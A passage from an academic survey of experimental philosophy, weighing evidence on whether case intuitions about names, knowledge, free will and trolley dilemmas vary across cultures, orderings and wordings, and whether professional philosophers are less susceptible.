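Machery and colleagues gave two stories of this kind, both in English, to 31 Western students at Rutgers and 41 Chinese students at the University of Hong Kong. Of the Western students' answers, 56% agreed with Kripke, compared with 32% of the Chinese students' answers. A smaller pilot study with other stories had found 71% and 33%. The researchers had expected the same difference in two stories modelled on Kripke's example of the prophet Jonah, in which the description associated with a name fits nobody. In those stories the Chinese students agreed with Kripke slightly more often than the Western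 students, but the difference was not significant.

The Western figure is as awkward for philosophers as the gap between cultures. According to Machery and colleagues, almost all philosophers share Kripke's verdict, including most of his opponents, yet 44% of the Western answers went against it, close to the 50% expected from random answers.

Some of this disagreement may come from an ambiguity in the question. John believes he is talking about the man who proved the theorem, so a student who answers from John's point of view may choose the first option, while one who answers as a reader who knows about the theft may choose the second. These students need not disagree about names. Machery and colleagues admitted that the two groups might have understood the question differently. Later experimenters reported that the ambiguity had influenced Western answers, and it may be why Lam found no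 difference when using clearer questions in Cantonese.

Knobe nevertheless accepts that the difference is real. He cites two later studies that confirm it and one that gives reason for doubt. A 2020 meta-analysis of the follow-up studies gives a better estimate of the size of the difference, but it cannot remove a flaw that the studies share. The wording of the stories is still in dispute. D'Agruma (2024), in *Social facts, circularity and causal-historical connections in experimental semantics*, criticises an argument that Ding and Liu made in 2022 about the descriptions in such stories. So the difference in answers is well supported, but it is less clear that Chinese and Western speakers have different views about what names refer to.

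### Thirty studies against a hundred

Knobe thinks that philosophers have focused on the few early findings of difference and overlooked much more evidence of agreement. In 2019 he cited 30 studies by 91 researchers, with 12,696 participants. Some found the same effects in several cultures, and others found that children show the patterns already known in adults. The rest were attempts to replicate work on group differences. For example, replications of Buckwalter and Stich's work on men's and women's verdicts confirmed a difference for one case, the brain in a vat, but found none for ten others, including the Gettier cases and the Chinese room.

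Stich and Machery (2021), in *Demographic Differences in Philosophical Intuition*, accused Knobe of cherry-picking. They listed 100 studies by 205 researchers, with more than 40 million participants, that all reported differences between groups. Knobe's paper cited only four of the articles that reported these studies. Ten of the studies concerned the Knobe effect, his finding that people are more likely to call a side effect intentional when it is harmful.

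These totals do not settle much. A single online experiment, the Moral Machine, supplied more than 39 million of the participants, and Stich and Machery themselves call the grand total misleading. They also included responses to the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which asks mostly about general moral considerations rather than philosophical cases, and called this decision borderline. They counted differences between personalities and styles of thinking too, which matter to a restrictionist, but Knobe had made no claim about them.

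Some studies could appear on either list. The large Gettier study, with 2,230 participants, is on Stich and Machery's list because answers varied with age, personality and reflection, although it found agreement across cultures. Their list also includes Kim and Yuan's failed replication, with a reference to one of its footnotes, and a study of 8,778 people whose title describes moral intuitions as robust across gender, education, politics and religion. With that many participants in two equal groups, a gap of about two percentage points would be statistically significant. The same study can therefore correctly report both a difference and a striking similarity, so we need to know how large the differences are before drawing conclusions from how many there are.

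Stich and Machery make a better point about replication. The failed replications that Knobe cited all concerned findings from two provocative papers, which had attracted researchers who wanted to check them. As far as Stich and Machery knew, nobody had tried to replicate the cross-cultural and developmental studies that supported Knobe's view. Knobe, in *Difference and Robustness in the Patterns of Philosophical Intuition Across Demographic Groups*, does mention three later studies that replicated and extended one of these. In the original study, children heard about a boy who brings home a frog without caring whether it will please or upset his friend. By the age of four, when they could understand that he did not care, they were already more likely to say that he upset her intentionally than that he pleased her intentionally. Stich and Machery's point still holds for many of the other studies.

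### The same pattern at different levels

In this second paper, Knobe accepts many of the differences on Stich and Machery's list but argues that even the studies reporting them show remarkable agreement. An invented example shows how both can be true. Suppose researchers give two stories to two groups and count how many people say that the main character knows something. In the first group, 80% say so about story A and 40% about story B. In the second group, 60% say so about story A and 20% about story B. The groups differ by 20 points on each story, but they show the same pattern, because in both groups the figure is 40 points lower for story B than for story A.

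This result is useful to someone who wants to learn what influences the use of "know", since whatever distinguishes the stories had the same effect on both groups. A philosopher who uses story A as a counterexample relies instead on how many people say that the character knows. Most people in both groups do say so, but if the second group had given 45% and 5%, the difference between the stories would have been the same and that group's majority verdict on A would have reversed. Even with the original figures, 70% of all participants say yes to A and 30% to B, so at least 30% of them are wrong about each story if everybody means the same thing by "know". A shared pattern is therefore compatible with a good deal of the error that restrictionists worry about.

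A study of beauty with more than 2,000 participants in 19 countries resembles the invented example. People imagined disagreeing with someone about whether a thing is beautiful, then chose whether one of them is correct, both are, or neither is because correctness does not apply. The percentages varied between regions, but "one of them is correct" was the least popular answer everywhere. This is good evidence for Knobe's view, especially because he thinks philosophers would tend to favour that answer.

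In a study of intentional action, the Knobe effect reversed in some cultures. The main character was the head of a company in the United States and several other countries, and a high chief in Samoa, Vanuatu and Costa Rica. The experimenters suspected that deference to chiefs caused the reversal, so they gave some people in Samoa and Vanuatu the original story and others a version in which the chief was a commoner. Participants were much more likely to say that the chief had helped intentionally than that the commoner had. So the cultures may share a notion of intentional action and differ in what they assume about chiefs. Knobe counts this as agreement, which is reasonable if the question is about concepts. But a philosopher who had consulted only her own judgment about the chief story would still have been wrong to assume that everyone shared it.

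The third example fits Knobe's argument less well. A study of free will with 5,268 participants in 21 places compared two stories, one about a universe in which earlier events determine everything and one about a person who could not have acted differently but acts for his own reasons. The pattern differed across regions, with a smaller gap between the answers to the two stories in Asia than elsewhere. Knobe replies that answers about the deterministic universe were very similar across regions, but this is a similarity in the level of the answers, not in the pattern. He can reasonably point out either kind of similarity, but if one kind is enough to call an intuition robust, few results could count against him.

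Moral cases show the advantage of specifying the expected pattern in advance. *Situational factors shape moral judgements in the trolley dilemma* (2022) reports a replication in 45 countries of experiments that Joshua Greene and colleagues published in 2009. Participants judged whether someone may sacrifice one person to save several others from a runaway trolley. Greene and colleagues had found that the answers depend on whether the agent uses personal force, roughly pushing the victim with his own muscles, and on whether he intends the harm. In the replication, personal force affected the answers in all three groups of countries, Western, Eastern and Southern. Its effect depended on the agent's intention in the Western countries, but the evidence on this was inconclusive in the other two groups. The study found no strong link between the answers and how collectivist or individualist people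 were, which is a further reason for caution about explaining differences between Asian and Western students by their attitudes to community.

### What would settle the dispute

Both sides now agree that some judgments vary between groups and others do not. They disagree about how common and how large the variation is. Lists of published studies are a poor guide to this, because researchers choose which cases to test and journals choose which results to print. A better method would be to draw, say, 100 cases at random from philosophical books and journals and give them all to people in many societies. This would also address the complaint that Machery generalises from an unrepresentative sample of cases.

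Each participant should also judge some cases with an obvious answer. If people in one country call even plain knowledge "mere belief" more often than people elsewhere, the difference lies in how they use the answer options, not in how they view Gettier cases. The 2001 study included an obvious case of mere belief, the coin story, but only eight East Asian students answered it, and the published results contain no obvious case of knowledge. Participants should read the stories in their own language and answer questions that check their understanding. In each country, the researchers should randomly assign participants to versions of a story that differ in names, professions and wording. They could then compare the effect of country with the effect of such details, for example whether a character is a chief or a commoner.

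Detecting such differences reliably would take much larger groups than the early studies used. If 60% of one group and 80% of another give a particular answer, researchers need about 80 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the shares are 60% and 70%, they need about 350. They should also decide on their analysis before they see the answers. Sytsma and colleagues note that experimental philosophers have begun to do this more often and that their samples have grown.

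Such a study could also test Knobe's suggestion that cultures pass on views about morality and religion because parents discuss these with their children, whereas hardly anyone teaches children what to think about Gettier cases. If he is right, verdicts on moral cases should vary more between societies than verdicts on knowledge. If both vary about equally once the samples are large enough, Stich and Machery's view would be nearer the truth.

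The choice of participants matters as much as the choice of cases. Stich and Machery point out that most psychological research relies on people from rich Western countries, mainly university students. The two founding studies included East Asian participants, but they were students at an American university in the first study and at an English-speaking university in the second. These students probably had more in common with Western students than most people in China do, so either study could have missed differences that exist outside universities. Stich and Machery know of no study that compares philosophical intuitions across racial groups.

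Few of the results come from people in small-scale societies. In Daily Nous' *Philosophical Intuitions and Demographic Differences*, Machery and Stich describe their Geography of Philosophy project, which studies judgments about knowledge, understanding and wisdom in industrialised and small-scale societies. Existing studies of small-scale societies mostly concern moral cases and often have very few participants. Stich and Machery's list includes five experiments on Mayan moral judgments with 30 or 31 people each. If half of 30 people say that an action is wrong, the true share in their community could be anywhere from about a third to about two thirds.

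## Do case judgments change with order and wording?

Larger samples from more societies would show whether groups differ in their verdicts, but not whether a reader would have given a different verdict if she had read the case after another story or with different wording. This kind of instability is harder to explain away than a cultural difference, because readers are randomly assigned to versions. But several of the best-known order and wording effects have failed to replicate.

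### Truetemp after other stories

The philosopher Keith Lehrer introduced the Truetemp case in 1990 as an objection to reliabilism, the theory that knowledge is true belief produced by a sufficiently reliable process. A surgeon implants a device in Mr. Truetemp's head that measures the temperature accurately and makes him think of it. He does not know the device is there, is only slightly puzzled that he thinks about the temperature so much, and never checks a thermometer. At one moment he thinks it is 104 degrees, and it is. Reliabilism implies that he knows this, but Lehrer judged that he does not.

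In 2008 Stacey Swain, Joshua Alexander and Jonathan Weinberg gave students the version in which a falling rock alters the man's brain. The students rated the claim that he knows the temperature from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The average was 2.8 when students read this story first. It was 2.4 when they had just read a clear case of knowledge, in which a chemistry professor learns from a leading journal that two cleaning products form a poisonous gas. It was 3.2 when they had just read about the man with a "special feeling" that a coin will land heads.

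Swain and her colleagues concluded that verdicts on Truetemp were too unstable to count against reliabilism. They also noted that Lehrer had discussed clear cases of knowledge just before Truetemp, which might have made his readers more likely to agree with him.

The statistical evidence was weak. Knobe notes in *Philosophical Intuitions Are Surprisingly Stable Across Both Demographic Groups and Situations* (2021) that two of the three main results were barely significant at the usual 0.05 threshold, that the third just missed it, and that results like these seldom replicate. Adrian Ziółkowski repeated the experiment once in Polish and twice in English, and *The Stability of Philosophical Intuitions* (2019) reports that the earlier story made no difference in any of the three. Ziółkowski then ran three larger experiments with Machery and two other colleagues. They kept only participants who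 correctly answered a question about how often the man is right.

| Experiment | How he got the ability | Measure | Truetemp first | After the chemist | After the coin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (1,626 people) | Falling rock | Average rating, 1 to 5 | 3.61 | 3.47 | 3.53 |
| 2 (740 people) | Falling rock | Share saying he knows | 39% | 41% | 57% |
| 3 (555 people) | Implanted device | Share saying he knows | 61% | 65% | 68% |

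In the third experiment, a woman who sees an apple on her kitchen counter replaced the chemist as the clear case of knowledge. Clear cases of knowledge made hardly any difference in the three experiments. The only significant change was the small drop in the first, which was barely significant. This largely clears Lehrer of the suspicion, especially since the third experiment used his story almost word for word.

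The effect of the coin story is less settled. In the second experiment it added 18 percentage points to the share of people who said that the man knows, and chance would produce a gap that large less than once in a thousand tries. Ziółkowski and his colleagues lean towards treating the result as a fluke, because the coin story had no clear effect in the other five experiments. They add that the effect appeared only with yes/no answers and the story about the rock, conditions that have little to do with how philosophers use the case. Their first reason is good, but the second is weaker, since Lehrer ended his story by asking whether Truetemp knows. The coin story may have a modest effect on yes/no answers, but Truetemp is no longer a good example of an established order effect.

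The experiments also suggest that judgments depend on how the man got his ability, though they were not designed to test this. Among people who read Truetemp first and had to answer yes or no, 39% said that the man whose brain was rearranged by a rock knows the temperature, compared with 61% for the man with the implant. These were separate experiments, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. If the groups were alike, and if it makes no difference to knowledge whether a rock or a surgeon gave the man his ability, then about half of the answers were wrong, whichever answer is right. The difference might matter, because a surgeon designed the device to be accurate. But if a philosopher wrote the story without considering this, whether most people agreed with her would have depended on which version she chose.

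### Trolleys, disgust and reflection

One order effect has held up well. In the sidetrack case, someone can save five people by diverting a runaway train onto a track where it will kill one. In the footbridge case, the only way to save the five is to push a man off a bridge into the train's path. People are more inclined to call the diversion wrong if they have just judged the footbridge case, but reading the sidetrack case first has little or no influence on their judgment of the footbridge case. Judging a case in which a surgeon could kill one patient for her organs has the same one-way effect on judgments of the sidetrack case. Order also affects trained philosophers' judgments.

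Alex Wiegmann and Michael Waldmann explain the asymmetry by what readers attend to. In the sidetrack case, a reader can concentrate on saving the five by diverting the train and give the one person's death little thought. In the footbridge case, the death is the means of saving the five, so nobody can overlook it. A reader who then turns to the sidetrack case keeps the victim in mind. If this explanation is right, the footbridge case should not influence a case in which saving people already draws attention to the death. They tested this with a story in which someone pushes three people out of the train's way and thereby causes another person's death, and found no order effect.

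Their result shows that order effects can be narrow and partly predictable, but not which verdict on the sidetrack case is right. Reading the footbridge case first may improve readers' judgment, as Horne and Livengood suggested earlier cases can, if they would otherwise neglect the victim, but it distorts their judgment if it makes them transfer a feeling about pushing to a case without any pushing.

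Later research has found little evidence for some other influences that once seemed well supported. Researchers had reported that people judge others more harshly when something unrelated disgusts them. In one experiment with 57 participants, those who drank a bitter liquid gave much harsher verdicts than those who drank something sweet. A repetition with 1,137 participants found no such effect. Justin Landy and Geoffrey Goodwin pooled 51 studies of disgust, in which participants did things like sit at filthy desks or listen to people vomiting. They found a small average effect, which vanished once they allowed for journals' tendency to publish positive results. In *Philosophical Intuitions Are Surprisingly Stable*, Knobe admits that he used to believe in these effects.

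Attempts to make people think harder, or less hard, have also mostly failed to change their verdicts. Joshua Greene and colleagues had participants judge moral dilemmas while watching a stream of numbers for the digit 5. The distraction slowed down those who chose to sacrifice one person to save several, but it did not make that choice less common. Markus Kneer and colleagues tried to make people more reflective about four philosophical cases, including a Gettier case and the Gödel story, by imposing a delay, paying participants, asking them to give reasons, or encouraging an analytic frame of mind. None of these changed the verdicts. This also weakens Kauppinen's hope that irrelevant influences would fade with reflection, although a delay in a questionnaire allows much less reflection than months of discussion.

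### What the replication project measured

These failures don't seem typical of experimental philosophy as a whole. Florian Cova and colleagues repeated 40 published studies and reported the results in 2021. Of the studies that had originally reported a significant effect, roughly 78% produced one in the same direction when repeated. The teams who ran the repetitions judged about the same share to be successful. When Cova and colleagues compared the size of the effects instead, the rate was about 71%. A similar project in psychology had confirmed fewer than half of 100 studies.

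These rates measure how often a published effect reappears, not how often people's verdicts are stable. Knobe separates two kinds of study that the overall rate combines. Most experiments in the field change something in the story or the question, and Cova and colleagues successfully replicated 90% of the ones they repeated. Other studies keep the text the same and change the circumstances, such as the smell of the room or the preceding story. Almost none of the effects from these studies have reappeared when others tried to reproduce them.

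The 90% figure gives restrictionists some support, because it means that wording does influence verdicts. Whether this is a problem depends on which words the experimenters changed. People should answer differently if the changed detail bears on the answer, for example if it gives a character better evidence. Different answers to two versions show that someone is wrong only if both versions describe the same situation and ask the same question.

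Descriptions of gains and losses come closest to meeting this condition. If a rescue plan saves 200 of 600 people, 400 die, but people often prefer the plan when it is described by the number saved. In 2021, Kelsey McDonald and colleagues pooled about a hundred published articles on such framing effects in moral judgment. They measured the effect as d, the difference between two groups' average answers divided by the typical spread of the answers. When different people read the two descriptions, d was about 0.5, which psychologists call medium, but it fell to about 0.2 after correction for publication bias. So describing an outcome as a gain or a loss has a real effect, unlike incidental disgust, but probably a smaller one than the published experiments suggest.

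### How much error a framing effect proves

Suppose that half of the participants read one wording of a yes/no question and half read another, and that the wordings ask exactly the same thing. Let *p* be the share who say yes to the first wording and *q* the smaller share who say yes to the second. If the right answer is yes, everyone who said no to the second wording is wrong, and they make up at least *p* − *q* of that group. If the right answer is no, everyone who said yes to the first wording is wrong, and they too make up at least *p* − *q* of their group. Either way, average accuracy over the two groups is at most

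1 − (*p* − *q*)/2.

A gap of 20 points therefore means that at least 10% of all answers are wrong, so average accuracy could be as high as 90%. But it reaches 90% only if the shares answering yes are 100% and 80%, or 20% and 0%. If the shares are 70% and 50%, then 60% of all participants said yes and 40% said no, so at most 60% can be right, and only 40% are right if the correct answer is no. Participants who give the same answer may also do so for bad reasons.

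Joanna Demaree-Cotton argued in 2016 that the framing effects found in studies of moral intuitions are too small to make those intuitions unreliable. Sytsma and colleagues cite her argument as a reason to doubt that such studies can support the restrictionist challenge. If the answers follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.5 on McDonald's measure corresponds to a gap of at most about 20 percentage points between two groups' yes answers, and an effect of 0.2 to a gap of at most about 8 points. Gaps of this size prove only that at least 4% to 10% of answers are wrong. Demaree-Cotton is therefore right on one point, that such gaps alone do not show that moral intuitions are unreliable.

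However, a small gap between framings is not evidence that case judgments are reliable, because people may be almost evenly split overall. If 70% give an answer under one framing and 50% give it under the other, the overall split counts more against reliability than the gap does. Demaree-Cotton's argument succeeds against a critic who relies on framing effects alone.

The gap can also understate how many people the wording influences. Suppose 70 of 100 people would say yes to the first wording and 50 to the second. If everyone who accepts the second also accepts the first, 20 people would change their answer. But if 20 people would say yes to both, 50 only to the first and 30 only to the second, then 80 would change their answer, and most of the changes would cancel out. An experimenter could find out which is true by giving the same people both wordings some weeks apart, and also measuring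 how many change their answer when the wording stays the same.

An average gap of 8 points could mean 8 points on every case, or 40 points on one case in five and none on the others. If the gap is spread evenly, a philosopher who asks a few people about each case will seldom get a misleading majority. If it is concentrated, she may be badly misled about one case in five, and whether she can protect herself depends on whether she can tell which cases they are.

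### Whether a judge can tell which verdicts will hold

Wright concluded in 2010 that people have some awareness of how stable their own verdicts are. She gave participants the stories about the chemist, the coin and Truetemp, and one about Suzy, who sees the only real barn in an area full of fake barns built for a film. After each verdict she asked how confident they were. Verdicts on Truetemp changed with the order: 55% said that he knows after the coin story, compared with 40% after the chemist and 26% after the barn. Verdicts on the two clear cases, the chemist and the coin, were steady, and participants were more confident about them. If people do have this awareness, they can sometimes tell before any test which verdicts to rely on, contrary to step 5 of the restrictionists' core argument.

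Confidence could help philosophers pick out stable judgments even if it is an imperfect guide. Suppose that judgments about 10 of 100 cases are unstable, and that people feel unsure about 8 of the unstable cases and 18 of the stable ones. A philosopher who sets aside all 26 doubtful cases has 74 left, of which two are unstable. If she bases her theory on five of these, picked at random, the chance that all five are stable is about 87%, compared with about 58% for five picked at random from the original 100.

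The replications complicate Wright's conclusion, though, because Truetemp was her main example of an unstable case. In the second of the larger experiments, Ziółkowski and his colleagues found that the coin story raised the share of people who credited the man with knowledge, as Wright had reported. But the barn story also raised it, to 52%, whereas Wright had found a decrease. If verdicts on Truetemp are mostly stable, participants' low confidence was not a sign of instability, and may instead have reflected the difficulty of the case. In Ziółkowski's earlier data, Knobe found that ratings covered the whole scale and that many people chose the uncertain middle.

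Confidence that tracks difficulty would still be useful, since many people must be wrong about a case that divides them. But a philosopher mostly needs protection from verdicts that she feels sure of but that would have been different had the case been presented another way. We can learn little about those verdicts from two very clear stories. A better test would use the sidetrack case, where the order effect is well established, and ask people who have read it first how sure they are. If people whose verdicts would change with the order feel as sure as everyone else, confidence doesn't help with the verdicts the philosopher most needs protection from. Even a positive result would be limited, because the influence that changes a verdict could also change the judge's confidence in it.

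### Judgments that are stable and still conflict

Nichols and Knobe's experiment on Universe A, where earlier events determine everything, is often cited as an example of a framing effect. Most people in one group denied that anyone in that universe can be fully morally responsible, while most people in another group held Bill, who kills his family there, fully responsible. Sytsma and colleagues count this as instability. Knobe now disagrees, because the two groups answered different questions.

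He distinguishes several ways intuitions can be at odds. They are unstable if people answer the same question differently when something irrelevant about their situation changes, or if answers differ greatly between demographic groups. They are inconsistent if people's answers to different questions cannot all be true, as with their answers about Universe A. They conflict if separate psychological processes pull people towards opposite answers to one question. Such a conflict can be stable, since a person can be torn about free will every time she thinks about it, wherever she lives and whatever she has just read.

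Inconsistency is just as serious a sign of error. If nobody in Universe A can be fully responsible, 86% of those who answered the general question were right, but only 28% of those who judged Bill were. With groups of equal size, the average is 57%. If people there can be fully responsible and Bill is, 14% and 72% were right, an average of 43%. If people there can be fully responsible but Bill is not, the average is 21%. So at most 57% of the answers were right, because the two majority answers, which together make up 79%, contradict each other.

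The distinction changes how to respond. When a principle and a case conflict, philosophers have long looked for a reason to give up one or the other, or for a distinction that reconciles them. An experimenter can help by finding out what produces each answer. Nichols and Knobe suspected emotion, and reported that people judged a violent crime in a deterministic universe differently from tax evasion. Knobe now says that this explanation was false, and a later meta-analysis did not support it, so we still lack a good explanation of why people answer as they do about Bill's story.

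Knobe argues that the conflict between intuitions is itself stable. In the large study of free will across cultures, 47% of participants said that people in a deterministic universe can be free and 53% said that they cannot, with no significant difference between regions. Answers to stories about names also divide mostly within each culture. Pooled over many experiments, 56% of Western answers and 45% of Asian answers agree with Kripke. Knobe had expected much more instability and says he cannot explain why he found so little. Even if these answers are stable, they divide too evenly to be much help to the method of cases.

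He also found that more reflective people were more likely to say that nobody in a deterministic universe is free. Of those with the lowest score on a test of reflective thinking, 42% said so, compared with 63% of those with the highest score. He thinks such a finding might help philosophers decide which intuition to trust, instead of giving them a reason to distrust both. This is plausible if the less reflective people misunderstood what it means for everything to be determined, which a few comprehension questions could check. Without such a check, we know only that the more reflective people are better at resisting tempting wrong answers to arithmetic puzzles, which may or may not make them better judges of freedom.

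## Are trained judges steadier?

Professional philosophers have spent years thinking about freedom and knowledge, so they may judge cases about them better than even the most reflective lay people. According to the expertise defence, experiments on lay people therefore tell us little about philosophers' own judgments. Horvath once argued for it himself, as did Steven Hales, Kirk Ludwig and Timothy Williamson. Its defenders point out that mathematicians do not survey the public before accepting a proof, and judges do not ask passers-by what a statute means. They argue that philosophers likewise learn to notice fine distinctions and to understand what a thought experiment is for. When the defence became popular around 2010, nearly all participants in the experiments had been lay people, mostly American undergraduates.

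The defence requires philosophers to have skill in judging cases, not just more knowledge of philosophy than other people. Horvath distinguishes two forms this skill could take. On the master model, philosophers' verdicts are far better than lay people's, as a chess master's judgment of a position is far better than a club player's. On the immunity model, philosophers share most of their verdicts with lay people but are less swayed by irrelevant influences. Tobia, Buckwalter and Stich argued in 2013 that the defence requires philosophers' intuitions to be both different from lay people's and better. The immunity model seems to require only that they be better, since two groups can give the same answers on average while one is steadier.

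### Do philosophers reach different verdicts?

If philosophers were masters at judging cases, their verdicts should differ greatly from other people's. In 2012 Machery gave the story about Gödel and Schmidt to lay people and several groups of language specialists. Among philosophers of language, 84% agreed with Kripke, compared with 77% of the lay people, which was not a significant difference. In 2016 Horvath and Alex Wiegmann compared specialists in the theory of knowledge with lay people on three difficult cases and two obvious ones. Some average ratings differed, but in every case the two groups' averages were on the same side of the scale's midpoint.

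Schindler and Saint-Germier (2022), in *Philosophical Expertise Put to the Test*, distinguish philosophers who are immune to distortion from philosophers who are merely better informed. According to Horvath, they compared philosophers' and lay people's verdicts on six cases from theoretical philosophy and found significant differences on three. They also tested skills that an informed judge should have, such as recognising which features of a case are relevant. The groups differed on these skills too, but Horvath considers the two groups' answers fairly similar overall.

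In one of the six cases, a version of the story about Suzy and the fake barns, the averages did fall on opposite sides of the midpoint. The usual textbook verdict is that Suzy does not know she is looking at a barn. But the specialists in Horvath and Wiegmann's study said, on average, that people in such cases do know, and they were fairly polarised. Their training had not led them to agree on a verdict, let alone a demonstrably correct one.

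The similarity between philosophers and lay people supports Nagel's view that everyone uses the same capacity to judge whether someone knows something. But it is a problem for the expertise defence, because it makes variation among lay people harder to dismiss as irrelevant to philosophers.

### Order and wording

Experimenters have tested the immunity model more often. In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) had philosophers, other academics and people outside universities judge pairs of moral cases in different orders. One pair was the sidetrack and footbridge cases, and another was a drunk driver who hits a tree and one who hits a girl. The table gives the share of each group who rated the actions in the sidetrack and footbridge cases equally good or bad.

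| Group | Sidetrack case first | Footbridge case first | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophers | 54% | 73% | 19 points |
| Other academics | 55% | 71% | 16 points |
| Non-academics | 53% | 68% | 15 points |

Among philosophers with a doctorate and a background in ethics, the shares were 50% and 75%. The order also seemed to influence whether philosophers endorsed the doctrine of double effect, the principle that killing someone as a means of saving others is worse than killing someone as a side effect of saving them. Of those who read the sidetrack case first, 62% endorsed it, compared with 46% of those who read the footbridge case first.

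Rini, in *How not to test for philosophical expertise*, objected that philosophers already knew the cases and lay people did not, so the two groups had different tasks. A philosopher who has taught the trolley problem for ten years can repeat what she tells her students, whereas a layperson has to work out an answer. But a remembered answer should not depend on which case comes first. The philosophers who were swayed by the order may therefore have had no settled view, and their answers may tell us little about colleagues who do.

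Schwitzgebel and Cushman designed a second study to address this problem. *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* compared 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Of the philosophers, 77% said they were familiar with the trolley problem and the doctrine of double effect, 40% that they already had a stable opinion about them, and 20% that they were experts on them. None of these groups showed a detectably smaller order effect than other philosophers. The 99 ethics specialists in the comparison appeared to show a larger one. Among them, 26% rated the two actions equally when the sidetrack case came first and 56% when it came second, compared with 42% and 52% of the other philosophers.

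The researchers also asked a random half of the participants to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing each case, and made them wait at least 15 seconds before answering. They took about twice as long as the others, but the order of the cases influenced them just as much. On a scale from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad), participants as a whole gave the sidetrack action an average of 3.2 when they read it first and 4.2 when they read it second. This is a standardized difference of 0.62, which is larger than a medium effect.

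Schwitzgebel and Cushman concluded that order effects were about the same size for philosophers as for other academics. This is slightly stronger than their data support. Their percentages imply that order changed the share of philosophers who rated the two actions as equal by roughly 14 percentage points, and the share of other academics by roughly 27. The gap was not quite significant and the 2012 study found no similar gap, so it may well be due to chance, but the second study was too small to rule out that training halves the effect. It does show that order clearly affects philosophers too. The second study did not reproduce the influence of order on philosophers' views of the doctrine of double effect, which 59% endorsed after one order and 62% after the other.

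The results on wording are clearer. Participants chose between two responses to a disaster. In one version, a disease was expected to kill 800 people, and participants could save 200 for certain or take a one-in-four chance of saving everyone. Among philosophers, 32% preferred the gamble when the options were described by how many people would be saved, but 79% did when they were described by how many would die. For the other academics, the figures were 43% and 83%. Philosophers who said they already knew about this framing effect were just as susceptible to it.

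One might defend the philosophers by pointing out that both options save 200 people on average, so someone who considers them equally good can let the wording break the tie without error. David Mandel has suggested a different defence, that people read "200 will be saved" as "at least 200 will be saved", so the two descriptions differ in meaning. Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that experts on the effect would know the numbers are meant to be exact. They also argue that if Mandel were right, the wording should have influenced answers about the second disaster just as much, but those answers were closer to an even split. The defence based on a tie is more plausible, but it does little to help a philosopher who cites her preference as evidence for a theory, unless she can tell that the wording produced it.

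### Where philosophers did better and worse

Horvath and Wiegmann, in *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, tested five framing effects on moral philosophers and lay people. Overall, the wording affected both groups. Lay people's answers shifted more, but the difference was not statistically significant. The largest effect came from describing the outcomes of a disaster as people saved or people killed.

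Philosophers seemed less affected than lay people by the wording of a story about a shark. In the story, Carl can save five swimmers by making a noise that lures the shark towards him, but it will then kill a fisherman in between. Lay people were more likely to agree that he should make the noise if the sentence ended with the swimmers' rescue than if it ended with the fisherman's death. The wording had no significant effect on the philosophers. Horvath and Wiegmann acknowledged that the result would not remain significant if they corrected for having tested five effects, but they would bet on a successful replication. They found no sign in either group of the actor-observer bias, a difference in moral judgment between stories told in the first and third person, which Tobia and his colleagues had reported in philosophers.

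Horvath describes a 2019 study by Löhr in which philosophers were somewhat more consistent than lay people about Robert Nozick's experience machine, which would give anyone who entered it a lifetime of pleasant illusions. Even so, 29% of the philosophers answered different versions of the story inconsistently. Daily Nous' *Philosophers, Concepts, and Cognitive Biases* reports that philosophers were also better than psychology students at suppressing inferences that a word usually invites but that do not fit the context. A person who "sees" a problem, for example, need not be looking at anything. Yet the philosophers were no less prone to the bias that this skill should protect them from.

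In *Intuitive Expertise and Irrelevant Options* (2020), Wiegmann, Horvath and Meyer tested Peter Unger's claim that people become more willing to push the man off the footbridge if the story offers further options. People did become more willing, although pushing him and doing nothing were available in both versions, and ethicists were no less susceptible than lay people. Ethicists did worse in one respect, because which version came first had a highly significant effect on them and no significant effect on lay people.

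Knowledge of a debate also does not remove the influence of personality. In *Persistent bias in expert judgments about free will and moral responsibility*, Schulz, Cokely and Feltz (2011) measured expertise by testing what people knew about free will, not by their degrees. Extroverts were still more inclined than others to think that people in a deterministic world can be free.

Most of these studies concern moral cases, and they give no evidence that philosophers are generally steadier, though some philosophers may be immune to some influences. *Philosophical expertise under the microscope* argues for examining each kind of expertise separately, and claims that experiments already support the expertise defence in one instance. Horvath and Wiegmann also think such a limited defence might succeed, but they point out that philosophers could not know without empirical research which cases it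 covered.

### Why practice may not help

Weinberg, Gonnerman and colleagues (2010) had already given a reason to expect such results. In *Are philosophers expert intuiters?*, they used the psychology of expertise to examine whether philosophical training is the kind that protects people from mistakes. They concluded that people are generally poor at predicting who will become an expert and under what conditions, so philosophers' confidence in their own training is weak evidence that it protects them.

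1. People develop reliable intuitive judgment through practice if they find out promptly, and from a trustworthy source, whether each judgment was right.
2. Philosophers do not find out whether their verdicts on imagined cases are right, except from other people's verdicts.
3. So practice in judging cases gives us no reason to expect reliable intuitive judgment about them.

Kahneman and Klein, in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, support a version of the first step. They had disagreed about how far to trust professionals' intuitions, but agreed that it depends on whether the professionals work in a predictable environment and have had a chance to learn its regularities. Chess meets both conditions. A player who misjudges a position soon loses a piece, and she can use a computer to find out which move would have been better. Even so, a study of order effects in solving chess problems found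 that masters were susceptible and only grandmasters were immune. Horvath infers that immunity may require a very high level of mastery.

A philosophy student who says Smith knows that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket will soon be told that Smith doesn't know this. But her teacher learned this verdict in the same way, so the correction can make philosophers agree without making them right. Daily Nous' *Does Studying Philosophy Develop Special Skills That Improve One’s Intuitions?* presents a study by Maćkiewicz, Kuś and Hensel, who followed philosophy students for three and a half years. They attributed the changes in the students' verdicts to the answers they had been taught rather than to any improvement in skill.

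For the same reason, the comparison with mathematics and law is weaker than it looks. Other mathematicians can check a proof line by line, and a calculation can show that a conjecture is false. A lawyer who misjudges how a court will rule finds out when it does. The ruling also helps determine what the law is, whereas philosophers can't settle whether Smith knows by ruling on it.

Bach (2019) has the best reply. He argues that if expertise requires feedback, the same should hold for every task, including constructing theories. Philosophers rarely find out whether their theories are true either. So the argument from feedback either threatens all of philosophy, including the arguments of Weinberg and his colleagues, or gives no special reason to distrust intuitions about cases.

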